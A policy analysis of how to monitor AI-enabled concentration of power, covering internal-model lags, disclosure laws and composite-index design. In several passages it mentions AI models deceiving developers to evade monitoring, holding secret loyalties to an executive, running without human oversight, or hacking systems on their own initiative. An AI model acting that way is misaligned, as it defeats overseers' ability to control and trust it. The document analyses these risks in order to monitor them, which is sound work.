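Epoch AI regularly publishes measurements of how far downloadable models trail closed ones. The lag in general capability averages four months, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber capabilities. These figures compare only models that outsiders can already use, so they set a minimum for the gap between the best internal models and the best downloadable ones. They do not show how much larger that gap is.

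Outsiders usually learn about internal leads only after the fact. Besides its long delay with GPT-4, OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. The post argues that competition now makes companies release models fairly quickly. *Model access for third parties* predicts that delays will grow again and that, more likely than not, companies will not widely release AI that surpasses human AI researchers before they reach superintelligence. A monitor with only public data could not tell which forecast was right until the lead had existed for months.

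METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to a timely outside assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR was judging whether AI agents could start running without human knowledge or permission, but the same access would help anyone measuring an internal lead.

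The terms of that access would cause problems for a power monitor. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, until it approved the release of its non-public information. The companies could also have such information removed or made anonymous, although they had no right to approve the final report. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend or did not need for its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These compromises were reasonable for a first attempt at assessing risks across the industry, but a power monitor has to compare companies to measure one company's lead over the others.

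### Who can command a model, and for what

There is very little public information about who inside a company can direct its best models. Charnock and colleagues list what developers could report, including the tasks they give internal models, how long the models work without human steering, which uses are prohibited, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies publish much less specific information. Anthropic has said that staff widely used Mythos Preview late in its development, and OpenAI has said that researchers used its coding agent to monitor and debug a training run. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. These facts show that staff use AI heavily, but not whether a chief executive has a private version that nobody else can use.

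*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why permissions matter as much as the number of users. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for research. Some employees can also rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other systems. A list of the people with these permissions would be more useful for monitoring exclusive access than a count of everyone who uses the model for coding.

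Companies probably have such lists, since they must decide whose account can do what, so outsiders lack this information mainly because companies keep it secret. Other information may not exist. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether developers assess their internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they release. If nobody has tested how well a model plans a political campaign, an auditor could not find the answer in the company's files, even with access to all of them.

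Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who need information to exercise oversight but can only compel that information through oversight. When a model is on the market, its users, researchers, journalists and competitors produce evidence about it without the developer's help, but none of this evidence exists for a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

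Researchers can at least measure how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on their own models (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A monitor can use the index to see which facts are missing. It does not measure concentration, because a company could publish a great deal about its models while one person controlled all of them.

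The index is also out of date. It came out in December 2025 and scored models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, all of which newer models have since replaced. Its scores are also hard to compare over time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. This change could account for part of the fall in scores that the university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), takes as its headline.

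### How governments use AI

The most direct evidence about governments would be lists of the AI systems they use. A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to publish such inventories every year, but excluded defence and national security systems. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common template for describing their tools. These inventories help identify systems to investigate, but their length is a poor measure of danger, since an agency with 300 entries may just keep better records than one with 30. An entry for a system that checks public contracts also will not usually show whether any official can still refuse to sign them.

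The broadest international source covers rules on AI more than uses of it. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assesses 135 countries using more than 68,000 data points, which researchers collected in their own languages and legal systems. The average score is about 35 out of 100. In the areas reviewed, the researchers found evidence that governments were implementing their active policy frameworks in only 55% of cases. Just 28 countries have independent oversight bodies.

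The index's two forewords describe its finding on government disclosure differently. One reports that fewer than one in five countries require disclosure of their own algorithmic systems, and the other that fewer than one in five governments disclose their use of AI. On either reading, most governments do badly at something they demand of companies. But the two measures can differ, because a government can publish a list of its systems without any law, or ignore a law that requires one. A monitor would have to check the underlying indicator before using the number.

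One part of the index comes closer to measuring actual use. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for credible evidence that a government has deployed AI systems with unacceptable risks. Finding such evidence lowers the country's final score. This evidence is probably easier to find where journalists and campaigners can work freely. If two governments bought the same system for tracking political opponents, the one in the country with a free press would be more likely to lose points. A monitor using this method should therefore publish how thoroughly researchers could search in each country, alongside what they found.

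None of the index's 17 policy indicators specifically covers policing or the military, the areas that matter most for a coup. Its data also stop in September 2025. If a president had since used AI loyal to the president's office to replace the officials who approve contracts, the index would not show it, and even the next edition might show only whether the law required the government to disclose the system.

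### Who depends on which supplier

Financial regulators have done more than most to work out how to monitor dependence on AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examines the data authorities already collect and what they could add. It distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a vulnerability itself, from proxy indicators, which measure something likely to accompany it.

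A direct indicator of supplier dependence would be the number of critical AI services that rely on one provider, or the number of systemically important banks that use outside AI in critical operations. Authorities would have to get most of this data from the banks. Proxies for how widely banks use AI, such as patents, job advertisements and technology spending, are cheaper to collect and sometimes more up to date. The US Census Bureau, for example, publishes survey results every two weeks on whether businesses use AI.

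Two proxies for AI adoption can give different results. Among the largest US banks, the share of patent applications related to AI levelled off in the three years before the report, but the Census Bureau's survey showed US lenders' use of AI rising sharply in 2025. The groups of firms are not identical, but someone who watched only patents could have concluded that AI was no longer spreading through banking. For this reason, the Financial Stability Board recommends looking at several proxies together.

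Some risks can be monitored only through a proxy. Regulators worry that many firms using similar AI could sell the same assets at once, but they have no direct measure of how trading models interact. The Financial Stability Board suggests counting how many firms use the same pre-trained model. That count would show a shared dependence, but not whether the firms would behave alike in a crisis.

The Financial Stability Board's case study of generative AI follows the supply chain through chips, cloud services, training data, models and applications. At each point, an authority would ask how critical the service is, how few companies provide it, how easily a customer could switch, and how many institutions would suffer if it failed. Ease of switching matters most for measuring power, because a bank that would need two years to change suppliers probably cannot refuse a supplier's demands, as it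 could if the change took a week. The Board found little evidence that authorities examine this in depth.

Some of the most detailed public figures come from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulators. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of the AI uses that firms reported in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model providers made up 44% of all the model providers firms named, up from 18%. Firms considered only about 16% of the uses implemented by outside suppliers highly material, so dependence had become more concentrated before it became critical, at least by their own judgement.

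The authorities reported several obstacles. The Financial Stability Board received 28 or 29 responses (its wording is ambiguous) from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Firms answering the same questions used different definitions. After buying and modifying a model, some called it a third-party model and others called it their own. Voluntary surveys attracted an unrepresentative group of firms. Many AI suppliers were outside the financial regulators' authority, so surveys generally asked customers about their dependence on these suppliers, although the suppliers could have described it better.

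These difficulties arose in a sector where firms are used to answering regulators' questions. A monitor of power concentration would face them across the whole economy, possibly without any legal right to ask. One lesson that carries over easily is to keep surveys short and simple. One authority attributed its very high response rate on a voluntary survey to simple questions, and members recommended cutting surveys to a few high-value questions.

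Outages of AI services can provide some evidence of dependence without a survey. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. A monitor could also record what stops working in hospitals, ministries and newsrooms when a major AI service fails. This would mostly show short-term dependence, because an office that can manage without AI for an hour might not be able to do so for a month.

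### The sources side by side

The table gives the best available source for each kind of information, with the main reason a monitor could not rely on it alone.

| Information | Source and who controls it | Coverage | Updates and delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership | Epoch AI, using companies' and analysts' figures | Largest US owners, xAI and China as one group | Draws on quarterly results; April 2026 release described the end of 2025 | Rental contracts are secret |
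| Chip use | Epoch AI, using what developers disclose | Five developers | September 2026 release described December 2025 | Late, and imprecise for divisions of large companies |
| Data centres | Epoch AI, using satellite images and permits | About 46% of capacity | Coverage estimate dated 3 December 2026 | Coverage changes, so totals are not comparable |
| Internal models | METR, with companies' consent | Four companies | Pilot in early 2026; METR planned another for late 2026 | Companies can keep details secret |
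| Command of internal models | AI companies | Scattered statements | No common schedule | Secret or never recorded |
| Government use | Adams and colleagues at the Global Center on AI Governance | 135 countries, mostly their rules | Second edition, with data to September 2025 | Uses are often undisclosed |
| Supplier dependence | National financial authorities, surveyed by the Financial Stability Board | Financial firms in some countries | Annual at most | Definitions are not comparable |

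### How uneven data could bias a monitor

Market data are the richest because a sale involves at least two parties and often leaves evidence with others. Nvidia reports its revenue to investors, analysts sell estimates of who its customers are, and a company building a data centre needs a permit. But an order from a chief executive to an internal model, or from a minister to an AI system in the security services, need not involve any outsider, and the person giving it may have good reason to hide it.

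A monitor built from whatever data is available would therefore cover companies much more closely than governments. Suppose it has ten indicators for companies and two for governments, and each has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 65% for companies and 19% for governments. The larger set of indicators would also be more likely to detect a real problem at companies. After a few years, the record would contain far more warnings about companies even if governments were just as dangerous, and readers could easily conclude that companies were the greater danger.

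Market data can also count a government's computing capacity as a company's. If a security service rented chips from Amazon, Epoch's method would count them as Amazon's. The "China" category covers companies and does not show which chips the Chinese government could command. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies own most AI supercomputers and have outpaced governments and universities, but a government that owns few chips may still have the legal power or military force to take control of someone else's.

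Uneven disclosure can also favour the more secretive of two companies. A threshold might require 95% confidence that a developer uses more than 1.2 million H100-equivalents. On Epoch's figures for December 2025, OpenAI would cross it because its range starts at about 1.25 million, while Google DeepMind would not because its range starts at about 1.0 million, even though the upper end is higher than OpenAI's. The more open company would get the warning, and other developers might decide to stop publishing.

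Watching companies closely is still justified, since they build the leading models and exclusive access may appear there first. But a monitor should not treat missing data as reassuring. For every actor it watches, it should publish what it could not observe and which kind of gap was responsible, and show "unknown" where it has no reading. New effort should go where the free data are worst. Asking every ministry a few simple questions, such as which decisions AI can make without an official's approval and who can change the system's instructions, would probably be more informative than another estimate of Google's share of chips.

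## Disclosure laws that could supply the data

A legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority could fill some of the gaps left by voluntary disclosure. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's starts in stages in 2027 and 2028. The European Union's AI Act already binds developers of general-purpose models, although EU lawmakers have postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The White House Accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary promises, and three federal proposals before the US Congress are not law. Legislators wrote the state laws to prevent accidents and misuse, so they reveal a fair amount about how dangerous a model is but very little about who can give it orders.

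### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

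A large developer in California must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

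The public can read the framework and the transparency report. The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries. From 2027 the Office will send the governor and legislature an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so a monitor could learn that incidents had increased but not at which company.

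These documents supply only one of the two dates needed to calculate the lag between internal use and release. The transparency report gives the release date, but none of the state laws specifically requires a developer to disclose when its staff began using the model. The definition of release also favors developers, because SB 53 counts a model as deployed once any third party can use it, unless that access is mainly for development or evaluation. Anthropic's limited offer of Mythos Preview to its partners would therefore probably count as deployment, although the public still had no access.

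Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's version of the final text, copies much of SB 53 but is stricter on timing. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred, which can be before it has finished investigating. It also needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

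New York also requires large developers to say who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, though US securities law already makes most large shareholders of listed companies disclose their holdings. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the law's text does not make clear whether it will name their owners. Ownership is useful background for a monitor, but a chief executive with a 2% stake may have complete control over the company's internal models.

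The most promising part of New York's law for a power monitor is a clause that lets the office administering it consider further reporting or publication requirements if they serve safety and transparency. Campaigners could ask the office to collect the date of first internal use, or the number of people who can remove a model's safeguards. There is a reasonable safety case for asking, even though developers might object that these facts have little to do with catastrophic risk, because anyone who can remove the safeguards can also expose the model to misuse. California has no equally direct route. Its Department of Technology must review SB 53 every year, but only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

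Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The duty to file a disclosure statement and the protections for whistleblowers start in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as the main step beyond the other two states' laws. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether a large developer complies with the Act and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

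The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also assess how the company chooses and empowers the senior staff responsible for its controls. This assessment might show whether the head of safety can overrule the chief executive or has little real authority. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor mostly tests companies against their own safety standards. The auditor can therefore check a rule about who may command a company's models only if the company's framework contains one.

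### Why these laws reveal little about who commands AI

All three state laws centre on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

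A seizure of power could fall outside this definition if it consisted of hundreds of appointments, dismissals and contracts that injured nobody. The condition about human oversight also leaves out some of the most important cases. An attack in which an AI system hacks a ministry on its own initiative counts if the damage is large enough, but that clause does not apply if a chief executive orders the same attack and supervises it closely. The laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and a president's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge what is lawful.

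A large developer could follow all three laws and disclose nothing about a plan by its chief executive to bring its regulator under control. Suppose the chief executive makes the plan using a private copy of the company's best internal model, with the safeguards removed. The company does not owe the public a transparency report, because it has not offered the model to anyone else. Its summaries on internal use can leave the plan out, because winning control of an agency is not a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident to report. The engineer who set up the private copy could speak out, but SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Even they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or is creating a serious danger of catastrophe.

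Secret loyalties have a somewhat better chance of being disclosed. The definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that hid its loyalty to one executive from the rest of the company might qualify, but someone would first have to discover the deception and then connect it to the possibility of mass casualties or enormous damage.

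A monitor might get more from the rule that makes developers keep their own promises. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its published framework, which must describe the company's internal governance and how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders. A company could add a promise that two officers must approve any removal of safeguards, so that the chief executive cannot do it alone. That promise would be public and enforceable, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois could check it. However, no state law requires a company to make it, and a company can later drop it by publishing the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

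The $1 million penalty is also small, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company hiding a serious attempt to gain power would probably rather pay the fine than disclose it, so these laws work better on companies that care about their reputation or expect someone to check.

### The EU's AI Act

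The EU's AI Act relies mainly on disclosure to regulators, whereas California requires public reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, including the computing power used for training, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by a computing threshold, must notify the European Commission, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents.

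Systemic risk in EU law is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws. It includes foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of casualties. A regulator could reasonably interpret it to include the risk that a model helps someone dismantle democratic checks. But the duties concern models on the EU market, so it is unclear how much they require for a model that an American company uses only internally.

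A monitor could learn more about governments from the Act's register of high-risk systems. Public authorities will have to register their use of such systems, for example to decide who receives benefits. But entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Few entries are likely before the earlier date.

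### The White House Accord and the proposals in Congress

President Trump and six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

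The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

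If the companies keep these promises, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The board review also matters for power concentration, because a board is one of the few bodies that can remove a chief executive. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish their findings. The planned controls also focus on how models behave. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim as ensuring "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model that enters a system on the chief executive's orders may be behaving exactly as the company's leadership expects.

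The proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

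Of the three, the SAFE AI Act could help most with monitoring power concentration. An evaluator working inside the company could notice who gives orders to an internal model. Requiring approval before release would help less, because someone who wanted exclusive access to a model would never apply to release it.

### Provisions against needs

The table compares what a monitor needs with what the existing laws and the Accord provide.

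| What a monitor needs to know | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Whether a model passed 10²⁶ operations | Computing used for training, given to regulators on request | Not among the dated commitments |
| Internal models | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Unclear for models never offered in the EU | Auditors monitor safety, with no dated promise to publish |
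| Internal use | The same summaries, without a list of users or tasks | Unclear for the same reason | Controls on models' unexpected access to systems |
| Government contracts | No specific duty | Register of public authorities' high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not among the dated commitments |
| Military use | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk | Excluded | Not among the dated commitments |
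| Who can override safeguards | Large owners (New York and Illinois) and an audit of internal controls (Illinois, from 2028) | No specific duty | Board committee reviews compliance |

The rows on government contracts and military use are nearly empty, even though a coup would have to succeed in the armed forces and the civil service. SB 53 leaves a further gap because it does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract barred a company from telling anyone how the government used its model, the contract would probably override any conflicting duty to report to California.

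### Different versions for different readers

In the Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose disclosure duties that address control of AI. AI projects would disclose their models' capabilities in areas such as AI research, weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, even for models that only their staff use. They would report who uses AI, for what purposes and with how much computing power. They would also share their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave and that developers use in training it. A spec for a military system could show whether the system should obey the head of state or the law when the two conflict. Projects would also describe their safeguards against coups and assess the remaining risk.

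The authors accept that some of this information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. For the riskiest uses, such as military work and AI research, they would publish redacted versions and give fuller ones to several trusted parties, including a significant number of the project's own employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. Academics, allied countries, journalists and civil society groups would also receive information where possible. The auditors would need enough access to confirm that the information was accurate and the redactions justified.

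For example, a company might publish that nine people can remove the safeguards from its best internal model, that each removal needs two approvals, and that staff removed them 14 times in the last quarter. Legislators and a safety institute would also learn the nine people's positions and the reason for each removal. Auditors would see the names and access logs, and could discover that a tenth person had the same permission.

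Davidson and his co-authors add two precautions in case a project hides something. Whistleblowers would have secure channels and protection from retaliation, and AI systems would alert independent people if someone asked for help with a coup. The alerts are harder to design, because lobbying or searching for security flaws can look much the same whether or not the person doing it wants to seize power.

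### Objections to mandates

Companies worry about cost. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the trade group TechNet and others opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. Existing laws limit the burden by applying their heaviest duties only to large developers and by accepting documents that companies publish anyway, such as system cards for new models. Reporting who can remove safeguards should also be cheap, since companies probably keep such lists already. Audits are harder to provide. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that Illinois is requiring them before there are standard methods, qualified auditors or agreed standards of evidence. This is a good reason to start with simple facts, because checking a list of permissions takes much less specialist judgement than certifying that a model is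 safe.

A second drawback is that companies may write less down. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes fewer assessments has less to summarise. The duty to follow a published framework only partly prevents this, since the developer writes the framework. Requiring facts that a company cannot avoid having, such as the date staff first used a model, would reduce this problem.

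Developers also have real trade secrets, including training methods and plans for future models, so the state laws allow redactions. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The weakness is that the developer decides what to remove, although Illinois's auditors will be able to see the originals, which should discourage the most self-serving redactions. Few of the facts needed to monitor power concentration, such as how many people can switch off a model's safeguards, would help a competitor build a better model.

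The national security objection is stronger. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the people who can override a military AI system to decide whom to bribe or threaten, and a description of an unreleased model's hacking abilities might encourage someone to steal the model. These risks justify keeping names and technical details from the public, but not from everyone outside the executive branch, because the executive is one of the actors being monitored. Members of Congress from both parties already receive classified information about intelligence operations, so they could also learn whether one person can command a military's AI systems.

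The most troubling objection is that a mandate could increase the state's own power. A president with complete answers to the monitor's questions would know which company had the best model for political strategy or hacking, and which few employees to pressure to get it. This worry is plausible. Stan reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies. The regulators that Congress is considering would all be in the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints.

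One reply is that secrecy gives companies little protection from their own government, which can often learn what it wants through investigations, contracts or threats. If so, a disclosure mandate is mainly useful for informing everyone else, and it can do that only if the information goes beyond the government. California's quarterly summaries go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are not made public. Under SB 53, that office could also let companies comply with a suitable federal rule instead of filing incident reports with it, even if that rule didn't require them to send California anything. New York would still require companies to send it copies.

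Sharing each report with the governing party, the opposition and independent auditors on the same day therefore makes oversight more thorough, keeps the president from gaining a private advantage, and lets the others notice if the president acts on the report. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect such arrangements to be harder to abolish, because the people who would lose access would have a reason to resist. Names and access logs could stay with the auditors unless a court or a cross-party committee asked for them. The same duties should apply to government bodies that use AI, so that a ministry has to report who can override its own systems before it reads companies' answers.

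## Combining indicators into a dashboard or an index

Combining indicators of AI power concentration into an index, instead of showing them separately on a dashboard, requires deciding how much weight to give each one and whether a good reading on one can offset a bad reading on another. Those decisions can change which country or company looks most dangerous.

### Ten steps to a composite index

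The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The table applies the handbook's ten steps to a monitor of power concentration.

| Step | What the designers would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Theoretical framework | Define AI power concentration and divide it into dimensions, such as exclusive access |
| 2. Data selection | Choose indicators and record the weaknesses of each |
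| 3. Missing data | Estimate missing readings or leave out incomplete cases |
| 4. Multivariate analysis | Check which indicators rise and fall together |
| 5. Normalisation | Convert days, percentages and counts to one scale |
| 6. Weighting and aggregation | Decide how much each indicator counts and combine them |
| 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices |
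| 8. Return to the data | Find out which indicators produce a high score |
| 9. Links to other measures | Compare the index with, for example, democracy indices |
| 10. Presentation | Choose tables and charts that give a fair picture |

The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* marks six of its ten steps for building an index as also valid for scoreboards, another name for dashboards. The unmarked steps are normalisation, weighting, aggregation and the assessment of uncertainty. A dashboard therefore avoids much of the contested work. Its designers still have to define the concept and choose the indicators, which the Commission says may take up to two-thirds of the total time.

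**Missing data.** An index needs a value for every indicator in every case, so its designers must handle any gaps. Some gaps occur by chance, and other data can explain some of the rest. The hardest gaps depend on the missing value itself, as when rich households decline to report their income. Gaps in data on power are probably often like this, because a company where one person can remove a model's safeguards has a reason not to disclose it. The OECD warns that no statistical test can detect this pattern, and that most methods of filling gaps assume it is absent.

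Suppose three companies score 20, 30 and 40 on exclusive access and a fourth reports nothing. Filling the gap with the average gives the fourth company a score of 30, which makes it look ordinary. A more careful method, multiple imputation, tries several plausible values to show the uncertainty. But if those values are all based on companies that did report, they may all be too low. It would be safer to calculate the index twice, with 0 in the gap and then with 100. If the company scores 50 on three other dangers, and all four have equal weight, its average lies between 37.5 and 62.5, and the host should publish that range. The Commission advises aiming for data on at least 65% of cases for each indicator. Indicators of who can command internal models would fall well short of that today.

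The min-max method is a common way to normalise indicators, or put them on one scale. It gives the lowest reading in the group 0 and the highest 100, and places the others in proportion. A single outlier can distort the other scores. If five companies use new models internally for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 410 days before release, the company with the 40-day lag scores only 7.5, but it would score 100 if the slowest company were left out. The method can also hide a danger that is growing at every company, because if all five lags doubled, every score would stay the same.

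A power monitor should compare readings with reference points, such as 0 and 180 days, that stay the same from year to year. The choice of these points still implicitly affects how much weight each indicator has in the index. On a scale from 0 to 180 days, 18 more days of delay add ten points to a company's score out of 100, but on a scale from 0 to 360 days they add only five.

**Weighting.** The OECD points out that any set of weights, including equal weights, is a value judgement. In the earlier example of a monitor with ten indicators on companies and two on governments, companies make up 83% of the index if every indicator counts equally. If the two groups count equally, each government indicator counts five times as much as each company indicator. An index can also count the same thing twice, for example by including both a company's revenue and its number of paying customers. A high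 correlation between two indicators is a reason to check for double counting but does not prove it, since they may measure different things that happen to rise together.

Experts can set the weights by dividing a fixed number of points among the indicators, which the OECD considers workable for up to 10 or 12 of them. The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI used this method. Adeleke and colleagues explain that the 2026 edition gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 30% to enabling conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to civil society's engagement, partly because data on civil society are less comparable across countries. The OECD warns that giving more weight to better data favours whatever is easy to measure. That would be risky for a power monitor, because sales are much easier to measure than secret orders.

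### How the formula treats one extreme danger

Suppose a monitor scores two countries on four dangers, from 0 (no danger) to 100. The dangers are an AI workforce loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, exclusive access and weak oversight. Country A scores 50 on all four. Country B scores 95 on the first, because its army's AI systems obey only the president, and 35 on each of the others.

| Formula | Country A (50, 50, 50, 50) | Country B (95, 35, 35, 35) | Which looks more dangerous |
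|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Geometric mean | 50 | About 45 | Country A |
| Quadratic mean | 50 | About 56 | Country B |

With the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), Country B's lower scores on three dangers exactly cancel its extreme score on the fourth. *Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023) calls this property perfect substitutability.

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. For a given arithmetic mean, any imbalance between the scores lowers the geometric mean. Country B's score therefore drops to about 45, which makes it look safer than country A even though its president commands an obedient AI army.

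The quadratic mean is the square root of the average of the squared scores. Squaring gives high scores more weight. Country B's 95 contributes 9,025 to the sum of the squares and its other three scores together contribute 3,675, so the result rises to about 56.

The geometric mean is popular because it keeps a strong score on one dimension from fully making up for a weak score on another. The OECD recommends it for this purpose, and it suits most indices because they measure good things. If the four scores measured health, education, income and safety, country B should be marked down for doing badly on three of them. When the scores measure dangers, low scores are reassuring, and the geometric mean lets them pull the result down even if another danger is high. A country that scored 95 on three dangers and 0 on the fourth would have a geometric mean of 0.

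Designers can avoid this by reversing the scale so that higher scores mean greater safety. Country A then scores 50 on every dimension, while country B scores 5 on one and 65 on the other three. Country B's geometric mean is about 34, compared with country A's 50, so country B correctly ranks as less safe.

Some methods that do not allow such trade-offs have a similar weakness. The OECD describes a multi-criteria approach that, in its basic form, uses only the order of the scores. In this example, it would rank country A as more dangerous because A is worse on three dimensions and country B on only one, no matter how close B came to 100 on the loyal army.

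Even with the quadratic mean, a country that scored 60 on everything would come out above country B's 56. Designers who think country B should rank higher can use a higher power than the square. With the tenth power (and the tenth root at the end), country B scores about 83, and as the power increases its result approaches 95, its worst score. Choosing the power means judging how much several moderate dangers matter compared with one extreme danger, which data alone cannot settle.

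### The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index

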